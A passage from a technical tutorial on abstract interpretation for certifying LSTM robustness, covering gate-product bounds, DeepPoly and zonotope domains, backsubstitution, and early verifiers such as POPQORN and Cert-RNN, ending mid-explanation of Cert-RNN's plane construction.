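# Abstract interpretation for verifying LSTM networks: single-plane approximation and tighter reachable sets

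## LSTM networks, robustness certificates and abstract interpretation

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences. It reads its input one piece at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next, which makes it useful for speech, text and sensor readings. Like other neural networks, an LSTM can give a different answer after a very small change to its input. An attacker who adds faint noise to a recording of the word "stop" may get a speech classifier to output "go".

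Robustness verification tries to rule out such changes by proof. Testing cannot do this, because there are far too many altered inputs to try. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that an image of 784 pixels has 2^784 variants even if each pixel can take only two values. A verifier instead starts from the set of all permitted inputs, computes a set that encloses every output the network can produce from them, and certifies the prediction if every point in the enclosing set has the right label. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs, provides the rules for computing such sets.

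### The LSTM cell

An LSTM keeps two vectors between steps, a hidden state h and a cell state c. At step t it reads a frame xₜ, which is the part of the input for that step: a slice of audio, a strip of an image, a word. It then updates both vectors. In a notation close to that of Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the update is:

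```
f_t = W_f [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f      (forget gate)
i_t = W_i [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i      (input gate)
o_t = W_o [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o      (output gate)
g_t = W_g [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_g      (candidate)

c_t = σ(f_t) ⊙ c_{t-1} + σ(i_t) ⊙ tanh(g_t)
h_t = σ(o_t) ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

The brackets join the frame and the old hidden state into one vector. Training sets the weights W and the constants b. The sigmoid σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. f, i, o and g are pre-activations, the values before the sigmoid or tanh is applied.

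Each gate multiplies a signal by a factor between 0 and 1. The forget gate σ(fₜ) sets how much of the old cell state is kept, and the input gate σ(iₜ) sets how much of the new content, tanh(gₜ), is added. The output gate σ(oₜ) sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. After the last step, a final layer turns the hidden state into one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

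The first four lines, the addition in the fifth line and the usual final layer are all affine, meaning that they take weighted sums and add a constant. Affine steps introduce no approximation error in a verifier that works with linear bounds, because the result is a linear expression in the inputs and the verifier can store it exactly.

The LSTM cell is hard to verify because it contains two kinds of gate product: σ(x) times y, where y is the old cell state, and σ(x) times tanh(y), which occurs twice. Every sigmoid and tanh in the cell is inside one of these products, so the products are the only steps that linear bounds cannot represent exactly. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, mark the same two operations as the key challenge in their diagram of the cell. Each hidden unit needs three gate products per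 step, so a network with two layers of 32 units reading four frames, one of the small image classifiers that Lin and colleagues test, contains 3 × 32 × 2 × 4 = 768. Plotted over x and y, a gate product is a curved surface, and the verifier has to bound it above and below with planes.

### What a certificate states

Local robustness is defined for an input that the network labels correctly and a perturbation radius ε. The usual threat model lets an attacker change every number in the input at once, each by at most ε in either direction. The permitted inputs form a box centred on the original, containing every input within L-infinity distance ε of it, where L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. The network is *locally robust* at the original input if it returns the same label everywhere in the box. Local robustness at one input does not establish robustness at any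 other, and it means only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

The meaning of ε depends on the data. For images, it is usually a change in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For speech, Ryou and colleagues give it in decibels relative to the recording's peak, so −80 dB allows noise of up to a ten-thousandth of the peak amplitude.

Certified radii also depend on which frames the attacker can change. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, let every frame vary within its own ball of radius ε, which under the L-infinity norm is equivalent to one box around the whole sequence. Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN*, perturb one frame at a time, holding the others fixed, and report the smallest radius across frames. Their attacker is much weaker, so radii from their experiments are not directly comparable with radii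 for perturbing all frames together.

The *margin* is the true label's score minus a rival label's score. The network is robust at the input if the margin for every rival stays above zero over the whole box. A *margin bound* is a lower bound on the margin over the box that the verifier has proved. The verifier certifies the input if the margin bounds for all rivals are positive.

Ideally, the verifier would find the *reachable set*, all the values that the output (or any neuron inside the network) can take over the permitted inputs. In practice, it computes an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and usually more. This makes the verifier *sound*, because if the over-approximation contains no wrong answer, neither does the reachable set. Soundness is normally defined for exact real numbers, but computers round. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021),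 a textbook, cites work showing that networks verified in real arithmetic may not be robust at the level of bits. Singh and colleagues designed their analysis to remain sound under rounding.

Over-approximation makes the verifier *incomplete*. If the over-approximation contains a wrong answer, that answer may be one the network can never produce, so the check is inconclusive. Lin and Hong's procedure therefore returns either "Verified" or "Unknown". Showing that an input is vulnerable requires finding a permitted input that the network gets wrong.

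This gap can be large. Lin and colleagues ran three verifiers on one LSTM for handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.012. The earlier RNN-Guard certified 40% of the images, Ryou and colleagues' Prover certified 45%, and Lin and colleagues' own DeepPrism certified 83%. If the runs used the same images and DeepPrism's proofs are sound, then at least 38% of the images were robust even though Prover did not certify them.

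One measure of a verifier's performance is the *certified radius* of an input, the largest ε at which the verifier succeeds. It cannot exceed the true robust radius, which is below the size of any successful attack. Du and colleagues find it by binary search, starting from 0.5 and moving up after a success and down after a failure. As printed, their algorithm returns the last value without testing it, so a reported radius can be about 0.0001 larger than the largest one certified. That error is small compared with their average radius of 0.0187 for a one-layer LSTM with 32 units, which corresponds to a change of just under 5 of an image's 255 grey levels in one frame.

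The *certified accuracy* at a given ε is the percentage of tested inputs that the verifier proves robust at that radius. Lin and colleagues call it verification accuracy, and Du and colleagues call it verified accuracy. Ryou and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, test only inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so their percentages leave out misclassified inputs. One of the speech networks in Prover's evaluation classifies 83.6% of spoken digits correctly, so a certified accuracy of 90% there would mean that roughly 75% of all recordings are both classified correctly and proven robust.

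### Why exact solvers are rare here

Some verifiers avoid over-approximation. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines the network and a violation of the property into one logical formula, then searches for values that make it true. A mixed-integer programming solver conducts a similar search, but on an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Both suit networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x), because each ReLU has two linear cases and the solver can work through combinations of them. Even for these networks, verification is NP-complete, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

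Sigmoid and tanh do not split into finitely many linear cases. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that an algorithm can settle every verification question for networks with these functions if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether the second algorithm exists, and the question was still open as of April 2026, according to Bollig (2026) in *Verification of Neural Networks*. Gate products add no further obstacle of this kind, since Tarski's problem already includes multiplication. If one tolerates a small error in the computed output range, verification becomes NP-complete, which makes it decidable but still computationally hard.

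Longer sequences make verification harder still. The simplest way to give a recurrent network to an existing solver is to unroll it, writing out one copy of the cell for each time step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) identifies size as the main limitation of this approach, because unrolling for k steps makes the network k times larger, and k can reach the hundreds in applications. Ryou and colleagues note that the earlier mixed-integer work on recurrent networks handled only ReLU versions, not LSTMs.

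### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation gives up exactness in return for speed. It has two ingredients. An *abstract domain* is a family of shapes that a computer can store with a manageable list of numbers, such as boxes. An *abstract transformer* is a rule for one operation, which takes a shape enclosing the operation's possible inputs and returns a shape enclosing its possible outputs. If γ(a) stands for the set of points inside shape a, then a transformer f# for an operation f is sound when

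```
{ f(x) : x in γ(a) }  ⊆  γ( f#(a) )      for every shape a
```

Sound transformers stay sound when applied in sequence, so a verifier needs only one rule per kind of operation and can apply the rules in the order the network computes. Soundness alone is not enough, because a rule that always returned "any number at all" would be sound but certify nothing. Verifiers differ in how many unreachable values their transformers include and how much computing time they need.

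The simplest domain is the interval, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower limits to the sum of their upper limits. For an increasing function such as sigmoid or tanh, the new limits are the function's values at the old ones. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their limits.

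These rules already handle a gate product. In a worked example by Ryou and colleagues, one output-gate pre-activation lies in [0.4, 1.6] and the matching cell state in [−0.79, 0.62]. Sigmoid takes the first interval to [0.60, 0.83], tanh takes the second to [−0.66, 0.55], and their product lies in [−0.55, 0.46]. This range would be exact if the two arguments could vary independently, but the interval does not record which inputs lead to which outputs.

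A toy network from *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* shows how interval arithmetic loses precision. Let x lie in [0, 1], let y = −x, and let z = x + y. Then z is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts y in [−1, 0] and z in [0 + (−1), 1 + 0] = [−1, 1]. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic adds the two intervals without tracking that both came from the same x.

A *zonotope* keeps track of how neurons depend on each other by writing each one as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. The example here needs only one error term, e, with x = 0.5 + 0.5e and y = −0.5 − 0.5e. The e terms cancel when x and y are added, so the sum is exactly 0. Zonotopes represent affine steps exactly. For a nonlinear step, the verifier encloses the function between two parallel planes and adds a new error term to cover the gap between them.

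The domain that Singh and colleagues built into their DeepPoly system keeps the link in another way. For each neuron xⱼ, it stores a lower and an upper limit, and a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of neurons earlier in the computation.

```
l_j  ≤  x_j  ≤  u_j
b + Σ a_i x_i  ≤  x_j  ≤  b' + Σ a'_i x_i      (sums over i < j)
```

In the toy network, the lower and upper linear bounds on y are both −x, and those on z are both x + y. Backsubstitution replaces y with its bounds, so both bounds on z become x − x = 0.

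| Domain | What it stores for each neuron | z = x + (−x), with x in [0, 1] | Enclosure of a nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A lower and an upper limit | [−1, 1] | A box |
| Zonotopes | A centre and a coefficient for each shared error term | 0 | Two parallel planes |
| DeepPoly | One lower and one upper linear bound, plus an interval | 0 | Two planes that may tilt differently |

DeepPoly can tilt its two planes separately, so it can use enclosures that a zonotope cannot express. Singh and colleagues allow only one linear bound on each side, accepting a looser enclosure to keep the number of bounds from growing exponentially. If every neuron had two lower bounds, a sum of two neurons would have four, one for each way of picking them, and a sum of p neurons would have 2^p.

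The same cancellation can decide whether a certificate succeeds. Singh and colleagues analyse a small ReLU network with output scores u + v + 1 and v, where u and v are neurons in the previous layer. Bounded separately, the scores lie in [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting these ranges gives a margin in [−1, 5.5], which includes negative values, so the verifier cannot certify the prediction. If it subtracts the linear expressions first, v cancels and the margin becomes u + 1. DeepPoly bounds this between 1 and 4, which certifies the prediction. The true range, worked out by hand, is 1 to 3, so DeepPoly's bound is still an over-approximation.

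A verifier should therefore bound the margin directly, as Ryou and colleagues do. Du and colleagues' published test instead compares the lowest value of the true score with the highest value of each rival score, which discards the shared error terms that their zonotopes have kept until then. Lin and Hong's criterion also bounds the scores separately.

All four pre-activations in an LSTM depend on the same input frame and the same previous hidden state. Linear bounds preserve this shared dependence through the affine steps. At each gate product, however, the verifier has to bound the result with a lower and an upper plane, and any slack in those planes carries into the cell state or the hidden state, and then into every later step.

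## Carrying a set of perturbed inputs through the time steps

A verifier that uses linear bounds works through an LSTM in the order in which the network computes, one time step after another. For a one-layer network, a run goes like this:

1. Replace every input number v by the interval [v − ε, v + ε]. The hidden and cell states before the first frame are constants, so their intervals have zero width.
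2. Write the pre-activations f, i, o and g as weighted sums of the current frame and the previous hidden state.
3. Compute an interval for each pre-activation.
4. Take the two gate products that make up the cell state, σ(f) times the old cell state and σ(i) times tanh(g). The intervals for a product's two arguments, x and y, form a rectangle. Over that rectangle, find one plane below the product and one above it, for example by linear programming.
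5. Add the planes of the two products. This gives a lower and an upper linear bound on the new cell state. Compute its interval.
6. Find planes for the third product, σ(o) times tanh(c), over the rectangle formed by the intervals for o and the new cell state. They bound the new hidden state.
7. Return to stage 2 with the next frame.
8. After the last frame, write the margin over one rival label as a weighted sum of hidden-state entries and compute a lower bound on it. Repeat for every rival. One speech classifier that Ryou and colleagues verify has 35 labels, so each recording needs 34 margin bounds.

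Stages 3, 5 and 8 each require the range of a linear expression. Ryou and colleagues compute it by backsubstitution because interval arithmetic would treat the terms as independent, even though they share inputs.

### Backsubstitution on a two-step network

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, derived such bounds for recurrent networks, starting from a network without gates that reads two frames. With the margin m as the quantity to bound, the network is:

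```
z₁ = U h₀ + V x₁ + b        h₁ = φ(z₁)
z₂ = U h₁ + V x₂ + b        h₂ = φ(z₂)
m  = w · h₂ + d
```

Here φ is an activation function such as tanh, and w is the true label's row of output weights minus the rival's row. Suppose the verifier already has an interval for every entry of z₁ and z₂. Over its interval, each neuron has two lines that enclose φ:

```
α_L z + β_L  ≤  φ(z)  ≤  α_U z + β_U
```

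The margin m is a sum of terms w_r φ(z₂,r), plus d. To bound m from below, the verifier replaces each term with an expression that is never larger. It uses the lower line for φ when w_r is positive and the upper line when w_r is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. For example, if φ lies between 0.2 and 0.5, then −3φ lies between −1.5 and −0.6, and its smallest value comes from the largest value of φ.

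Let α₂ and β₂ collect the slopes and intercepts chosen in this way, and let a₂ = w stand for the coefficients on h₂. After the substitution, the coefficients on z₂ are k₂ = a₂ ⊙ α₂, and expanding z₂ gives

```
m  ≥  k₂ · z₂ + a₂ · β₂ + d
   =  (k₂U) · h₁ + (k₂V) · x₂ + k₂ · b + a₂ · β₂ + d
```

The only hidden quantity left is h₁, with coefficients a₁ = k₂U. The verifier now repeats the substitution for h₁, and this time the signs of a₁ decide between the lines. With k₁ = a₁ ⊙ α₁, only inputs and constants remain:

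```
m  ≥  k₁U h₀ + k₁V x₁ + k₂V x₂ + C
C  =  d + Σ_t ( k_t · b + a_t · β_t )          (t = 1, 2)
```

The coefficients' signs depend on the expression being bounded, so a neuron's lower line may be used for one margin and its upper line for another. Each rival label therefore needs its own backward pass. An upper bound instead uses the upper line for positive coefficients and the lower line for negative ones.

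What remains is to find the smallest value of a linear function when each frame x_t may move a distance ε from its original value x̂_t in some p-norm. Hölder's inequality gives it in closed form:

```
m  ≥  k₁U h₀ + Σ_t [ k_tV x̂_t − ε ‖k_tV‖_q ] + C ,      1/p + 1/q = 1
```

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. Under the L-infinity norm, q is 1, and ‖k_tV‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. An attacker lowers the linear bound the most by moving every input number by ε against the sign of its coefficient. Each move lowers the bound by ε times the coefficient's absolute value. For p = 2, the dual is again the 2-norm. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses the same closed form at every layer, because each layer's intervals determine the bounds for the next.

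This last step loses no precision, because some permitted input attains the minimum. The earlier steps lose precision each time they replace φ with a line. At any given input, the true margin exceeds the linear bound by a sum over all neurons and time steps, where each term is the gap between φ and the chosen line times the absolute value of that neuron's coefficient in a_t.

### The same procedure in an LSTM cell

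For an LSTM, the verifier uses planes instead of lines. Replacing a hidden-state entry with A·o + B·c + C passes its coefficient on to both the output gate's pre-activation, o, and the cell state, c. The cell state may already have a coefficient from the following time step, in which case the verifier adds the two. The sign of the total determines which planes to use for both products inside the cell state. The verifier then writes the pre-activations in terms of the current frame and the previous hidden state, and leaves the previous cell state as it is. It therefore carries two sets of coefficients back through the time steps, one for h and one for c. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) gives the general DeepPoly rule for a lower bound, which is to substitute the lower bound where the coefficient is at least zero and the upper bound where it is negative.

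Ryou and colleagues give a one-step example with two hidden units and a single input x in [−1.2, 1.2]. All pre-activations of unit 1 equal x, all those of unit 2 equal 0.5x + 1, and the cell state is just σ(i) times tanh(g). To certify the input, the verifier must prove that h₂ − h₁ is positive, where the subscripts now number the units. It has these planes:

```
h₂ ≥  0.04 o₂ + 0.46 c₂ + 0.01          c₂ ≥  0.07 i₂ + 0.27 g₂ + 0.09
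h₁ ≤ −0.09 o₁ + 0.66 c₁ + 0.14          c₁ ≤ −0.04 i₁ + 0.38 g₁ + 0.25
```

To bound h₂ − h₁ from below, we replace c₂, whose coefficient is +0.46, with its lower plane and c₁, whose coefficient is −0.66, with its upper plane. In terms of x, this gives h₂ − h₁ ≥ −0.036x − 0.057, which is lowest at x = 1.2, where it equals −0.10. (Ryou and colleagues print −0.11, and one of their intermediate constants does not follow from the line before it.) Because this bound is negative, the verifier cannot certify the input with these planes. The prediction is robust, however, since evaluating the network directly gives a smallest margin of about +0.10. Bounding h₂ and h₁ separately would have given a much looser bound of −0.34.

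The interval [−0.79, 0.62] quoted earlier for the cell state c₂ is wrong, because c₂ reaches 0.77 at x = 1.2. The lower plane for h₂ would also be unsound on that interval, because at c₂ = 0 the gate product is 0 but the plane is at least 0.026. The plane is sound over the range c₂ actually covers, about 0.23 to 0.77, so the error seems to be in the printed interval and not in the method.

### How looseness compounds

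The planes at each step depend on the intervals for x and y, which depend on all the earlier planes. Wide intervals give loose planes, because a flat surface fits a curved one badly over a large area. Loose planes then make the next intervals wider.

The error of a linear approximation grows faster than the width of the interval. Over an interval of width w, the straight line joining the ends of a curve differs from the curve by at most w²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative. For tanh, this bound is 0.024 at width 0.5 and 0.096 at width 1. Multiplying two varying quantities adds an error proportional to the product of their widths, so this error also quadruples when both widths double.

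Suppose, as a simplified example, that perfect planes would leave an interval's width w unchanged at each step, but imperfect planes add w². After six steps, an interval that starts at width 0.1 has width 0.21, and one that starts at 0.2 has width 1.50. Real sigmoids and tanhs level off, which eventually limits the growth, but by then the bound is usually useless.

Lin and Hong argue that an error at an early step does more harm than one at a late step, because it passes through the recurrent connections before reaching the output. This is a fair rule of thumb, but it is not guaranteed. An early gap can widen every later interval, but its direct effect on the margin is proportional to its coefficient in a_t, which shrinks on the way back through the time steps if the network forgets quickly. Their illustration does not isolate the effect of timing, because the early neuron has the interval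 [−0.04, 0.09] and the late one has [−0.02, 0.05]. With their ReLU bounds, the early neuron's two lines are therefore already about twice as far apart.

Counteracting the feedback takes time. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) points out that DeepPoly backsubstitutes from every layer, whereas backpropagation, the procedure for training networks, usually starts only from the last. In a recurrent network, computing the intervals at step t requires going back through all t steps. Four frames therefore take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 passes through a step per layer, seven take 28, and fourteen take 105.

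### What happens with more frames

Ryou and colleagues tested where in the sequence a perturbation is hardest to certify. They cut ten images of handwritten digits into seven slices each and fed them to an LSTM with 32 hidden units. Perturbing one slice at a time, they searched for the largest change they could certify, called the certified radius. With all three methods they tried, including Ko and colleagues' POPQORN, early slices had smaller certified radii than late ones.

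They attribute this to accumulated error, which certainly occurs. If frame 1 changes, all seven steps need planes with gaps, whereas if only frame 7 changes, the first six steps involve no uncertainty and so need no approximation.

Ko and colleagues saw a similar pattern on digits recorded as pen strokes, but suggested instead that a later point can actually move further without changing the answer because it influences less of the overall shape. Accumulated error and lower sensitivity would both make late frames look more robust, and a certified radius alone cannot separate them. But Ko and colleagues also found that the first point of one drawn "1" had a relatively large certified radius. Accumulated error is unlikely to produce that, so real differences in sensitivity probably explain part of the pattern.

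The experiments in which every frame changes at once are more informative. Ryou and colleagues certified the first 100 correctly classified images at a radius of 0.01, using several networks. These are the results for the version of Prover with a single plane on each side:

| Frames | LSTM layers | Hidden units per layer | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 92% |
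| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% |

Going from four frames to seven lowers the score by 33 percentage points. Adding hidden units does not lower it, although it multiplies the number of gate products. This suggests that looseness depends mainly on how many approximations are applied in sequence rather than on their total number. Adding layers also lengthens the sequence, and it lowers the score too.

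These are separately trained networks, however, and the seven-frame one might simply be less robust. Ko and colleagues' measurements make that less likely. For LSTMs with 32 units, they report the average certified radius alongside the average size of the perturbation that a known attack needed, both under the L-infinity norm:

| Frames | Certified radius | Successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
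| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The certified radius halves between four and fourteen frames, while the attack needs a larger perturbation. Ko and colleagues write that both generally decrease as the sequence gets longer, but in these LSTM figures only the certified radius does. An attack gives only an upper limit on the true robust radius, and perhaps this one works less well on longer sequences. Still, if longer networks were really twice as fragile, the attack would probably need a somewhat smaller perturbation, so it is more likely that the bounds get looser.

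### Losses before the first LSTM step

In speech classifiers, the set of perturbed inputs has to survive some processing before it reaches the LSTM at all. Ryou and colleagues let the attacker change the raw audio samples and measure the change in decibels:

```
dB(s) = max_i 20 log₁₀ |s_i|            level of the noise = dB(δ) − dB(s)
```

Here s is the recording and δ is the noise. A level of L decibels allows each sample to change by up to the recording's peak value times 10^(L/20), so the same level allows more noise in a louder recording. Raising the level by 20 dB multiplies the permitted change by 10, and raising it by 10 dB multiplies it by about 3.2. In a 16-bit recording that peaks at full volume, −90 dB permits a change of roughly one unit of the sample scale, and −80 dB permits roughly three.

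The preprocessing turns the samples in each frame into a few numbers that describe the energy in different frequency bands. Ryou and colleagues arrange it into four operations: multiply by a matrix, square each entry, multiply by another matrix, and take logarithms. Linear bounds pass through both matrix multiplications exactly, so only the square and the logarithm need approximate bounds.

For the square of a number in [l, u], the upper bound is the chord joining the two ends of the curve, and the lower bound is the parallel line that touches the curve at the midpoint. The two lines are (u − l)²/4 apart. Near zero, the lower line can go negative, where the logarithm is undefined, so Ryou and colleagues use flatter lower bounds there. For the logarithm, the chord is the lower bound, and their formula for the upper bound gives the tangent at the midpoint. They describe this tangent as parallel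 to the chord, but its slope is different. The formula is the right choice because it is sound and leaves the smallest area between the tangent and the curve.

Ryou and colleagues tested how much these linear bounds matter by replacing them with plain intervals and rerunning the single-plane version of Prover on a spoken-digit classifier, whose recordings average 14.7 frames. Certified accuracy fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB.

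Those are large losses for two simple functions of one variable. They occur because backsubstitution stops when it reaches a quantity bounded only by a constant interval, so the raw samples never enter the formula. The verifier then has to allow for an attacker who sets each of the ten frequency values in each frame independently. A real attacker cannot do this, because one audio sample affects many frequency values, and neighbouring frames overlap by 56 of their 256 samples. The experiment swapped both functions at once, so it does not show whether the square or the logarithm matters more. The drop is twice as large at the louder noise level, as one would expect if wider input sets make all the later planes looser.

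### Intervals over unbounded sequences

One advantage of plain intervals is that the computation per time step stays constant however long the sequence is. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked for which recurrent networks the intervals remain informative at any sequence length.

They found a class of networks in which the recurrence itself loses no precision. Each entry of the state has its own update, h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + u_t, where a_t lies between 0 and 1, and neither a_t nor u_t depends on the state. Multiplying an interval by a non-negative number and adding another interval gives exactly the set of possible results if the quantities vary independently. Since the entries never mix, no precision is lost from one step to the next. The class includes Mamba (a widely used state-space model), versions of the S4D model with real-valued decay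 rates, and minGRU (a simplified gated network).

The bounds can be loose even when the recurrence adds no loss, because computing the intervals for a_t and u_t can lose a great deal of precision within a single step. In trained models of this class, the intervals overstated the effect of a small perturbation on the margin by a factor of between about 500 and 178,000. That factor stayed nearly constant as the context grew from 256 tokens to 4,096.

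LSTMs are not in the class. Their gates read the hidden state, and their weight matrices mix its entries. Xie and Alanwar show what can go wrong with a recurrence on two numbers that multiplies the state by this matrix at each step:

```
 0.6   0.6
−0.6   0.6
```

The matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and shortens it by a factor of 0.85, so old perturbations die away. But because an interval has no direction, interval arithmetic has to use the absolute values of the weights. This removes the minus sign, and the interval's radius grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. For inputs within 0.001 of zero, the true state always stays within 0.005 of zero, but the interval radius is 0.09 after 20 steps and 23 after 50.

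They then build an LSTM around the same matrix. Its true reachable set shrinks in proportion to ε, but for every positive ε, the interval computed for the hidden state eventually widens to at least 0.94, taking longer when ε is smaller.

Trained networks behave similarly. Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer LSTMs and GRUs (a related gated design) on film reviews, then perturbed one word at different distances from the end of the text. With plain intervals, the median certified radius for a word 16 steps before the last was about a ten-thousandth of the radius for the last word. At 128 steps or more, plain intervals certified nothing. On the typical text, the true effect of a perturbation shrank over time, while the interval bound grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

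A good final backward pass is not enough if the intervals that determine the planes are already too wide, as a comparison of two linear-bound methods shows. CROWN, like Prover, carries linear bounds back to the inputs for both the intermediate intervals and the output. CROWN-IBP does this only for the output and takes its intermediate intervals from interval arithmetic. In a test of 20 texts per trained network, at a distance of 64 steps, CROWN-IBP certified none of the texts, while CROWN kept at least a tenth of its last-word radius on every one. Each CROWN bound took nearly three minutes to compute. Xie and Alanwar leave open whether any abstract domain of fixed size can track a gated network indefinitely.

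## The first bounds for the gate products: POPQORN, Cert-RNN and RNN-Guard

The early verifiers POPQORN (2019), Cert-RNN (2021) and RNN-Guard (2023) introduced most of the ideas for bounding gate products. Later tools outperform all three but still build on them.

### Why a gate product has no best plane

The product σ(x) tanh(y) forms a surface above the rectangle of possible x and y. For fixed y, the surface follows a sigmoid curve scaled by tanh(y), so it rises with x when y is positive and falls with x when y is negative. For fixed x, it follows a tanh curve scaled by σ(x). Near the origin, the surface is a saddle that curves upward where x and y increase together and downward where one increases as the other decreases.

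Even the four corners of the surface do not lie in one plane. Let x and y both range over [0, 1]:

```
f(0,0) = 0        f(1,1) = 0.557        average 0.278
f(1,0) = 0        f(0,1) = 0.381        average 0.190
```

A plane's height at the centre of the rectangle is the average of its heights at either pair of opposite corners. A lower plane can therefore be no higher than 0.190 at the centre. The surface there is at 0.288, so any lower and upper plane are at least 0.097 apart at that point. Du and colleagues derive the general difference between the two averages:

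```
½ (σ(u_x) − σ(l_x)) (tanh(u_y) − tanh(l_y))
```

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of each variable. The difference is zero only if x or y cannot vary.

There is also no single best plane. On the same square, 0.381y and 0.176x + 0.557y − 0.176 are both sound lower planes. Both touch the surface at three corners and have height 0.190 at the centre, but the first is tighter near (0, 0) and the second near (1, 1). Which one gives the better margin bound depends on the rest of the network.

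### POPQORN: planes by gradient descent

Ko and colleagues note that a pair of sound planes always exists, since two flat planes at the product's largest and smallest values are sound. In practice they use tilted planes. For each gate product, they find the three coefficients of a plane by using gradient descent to solve an optimisation problem, with the constraint that the plane stays on the correct side of the surface.

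This is slow because the best coefficients depend on the ranges of x and y, which differ for every hidden unit, time step, input and ε, so the verifier can reuse almost none of them. A one-layer LSTM with 32 units reading four frames needs 768 planes, two for each gate product, and the binary search for the certified radius needs a new set at every trial value of ε. With 16 GPUs, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours for 1,000 images cut into four frames and a day for fourteen frames, or roughly 4 and 23 GPU-minutes per image.

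Du and colleagues explain POPQORN's weakness differently, but POPQORN's own derivation contradicts their account. They write that it "leverages interval arithmetic to approximate the non-linearities" and so loses track of how variables depend on each other. In the derivation, as in the two-step example earlier, POPQORN carries linear bounds all the way back to the input frames before taking a minimum or maximum, and this preserves the variables' shared dependence on the inputs.

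POPQORN does use intervals to decide where each plane must be valid, but so does Cert-RNN. POPQORN also compares the scores' separate bounds at the end, as does Cert-RNN's published test. Elsewhere in their paper, Du and colleagues correctly describe POPQORN as "propagating linear bounds". In their conference slides, they criticize its "linear relaxations" and its gradient-based search without mentioning interval arithmetic.

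### Cert-RNN: parallel planes by formula

Cert-RNN replaces the search with formulas. It stores reachable sets as zonotopes, so the two planes around a gate product must be parallel:

```
A x + B y + C1  ≤  σ(x) tanh(y)  ≤  A x + B y + C2
```

A zonotope has only one linear expression for each neuron, so the verifier stores the plane halfway between the two bounds plus a new error term e:

```
z = A x + B y + (C1 + C2)/2 + ((C2 − C1)/2) e
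```

Du and colleagues choose the planes to make C2 − C1 as small as possible. Their printed version of this formula omits the constant (C1 + C2)/2, and so does their worked example, a small network without gates. In that example, the second label's score on the unperturbed input is 1 + tanh(3) = 1.995, which lies outside the printed range of 0.988 to 1.370. Restoring the constant changes the range to 1.762 to 2.143, and the example's prediction is still certified.

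For tanh alone, the construction uses two parallel lines. Their common slope is that of the chord joining the ends of the curve:

```
a = (tanh(u) − tanh(l)) / (u − l)
```

The curve has this slope at two points, where tanh equals −√(1 − a) and +√(1 − a). The lower line is tangent to the curve at the first point, and the upper line at the second. If a point falls outside the interval, its line goes through the nearest end of the curve instead. Over [−4, 0], the lines are 0.54 apart. DeepZ, an earlier zonotope verifier for networks without recurrence, uses the smaller of the slopes at the two ends, which puts its lines 0.99 apart.

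Du and colleagues offer two ways to handle σ(x) times tanh(y). The coarse one encloses the sigmoid and the tanh separately, then encloses the product of the results. Write s for σ(x) and t for tanh(y), with s in [l_s, u_s] and t in [l_t, u_t]. The planes for the multiplication are:

```
A  = (l_t + u_t)/2                    (coefficient of s)
B  = (l_s + u_s)/2                    (coefficient of t)
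C1 = −(l_s l_t + u_s u_t)/2
C2 = −(u_s l_t + l_s u_t)/2
```

This is sound because st − As − Bt equals (s − B)(t − A) − AB. B and A are the midpoints of the ranges of s and t, so s − B and t − A are each at most half the width of their range in absolute value. Their product therefore varies by at most half the product of the two widths, which is the gap C2 − C1.

This version adds three error terms for each σ(x) times tanh(y), one each for the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication. For σ(x) times y it adds two. This triples or doubles the number of errors, which Du and colleagues describe as tripling or doubling the error itself, but the errors can differ greatly in size. With x and y in [0, 1], the multiplication contributes 0.088 to the gap, the tanh 0.050 and the sigmoid 0.003, for a total of 0.141.

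The second method encloses σ(x) times tanh(y) in one step, so it adds a single error term. The surface's shape varies from place to place, so Du and colleagues split the problem into nine cases, according to whether each variable's range is entirely non-negative, entirely non-positive or on both sides of zero. They work out four cases in detail and handle the rest by symmetry or with the same construction. For σ(x) times y, where the sigmoid is always positive, three cases are enough.

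The first case, with x and y both non-negative, shows the idea. The slopes come from the two lines joining opposite corners of the surface, because one direction of plane is parallel to both:

```
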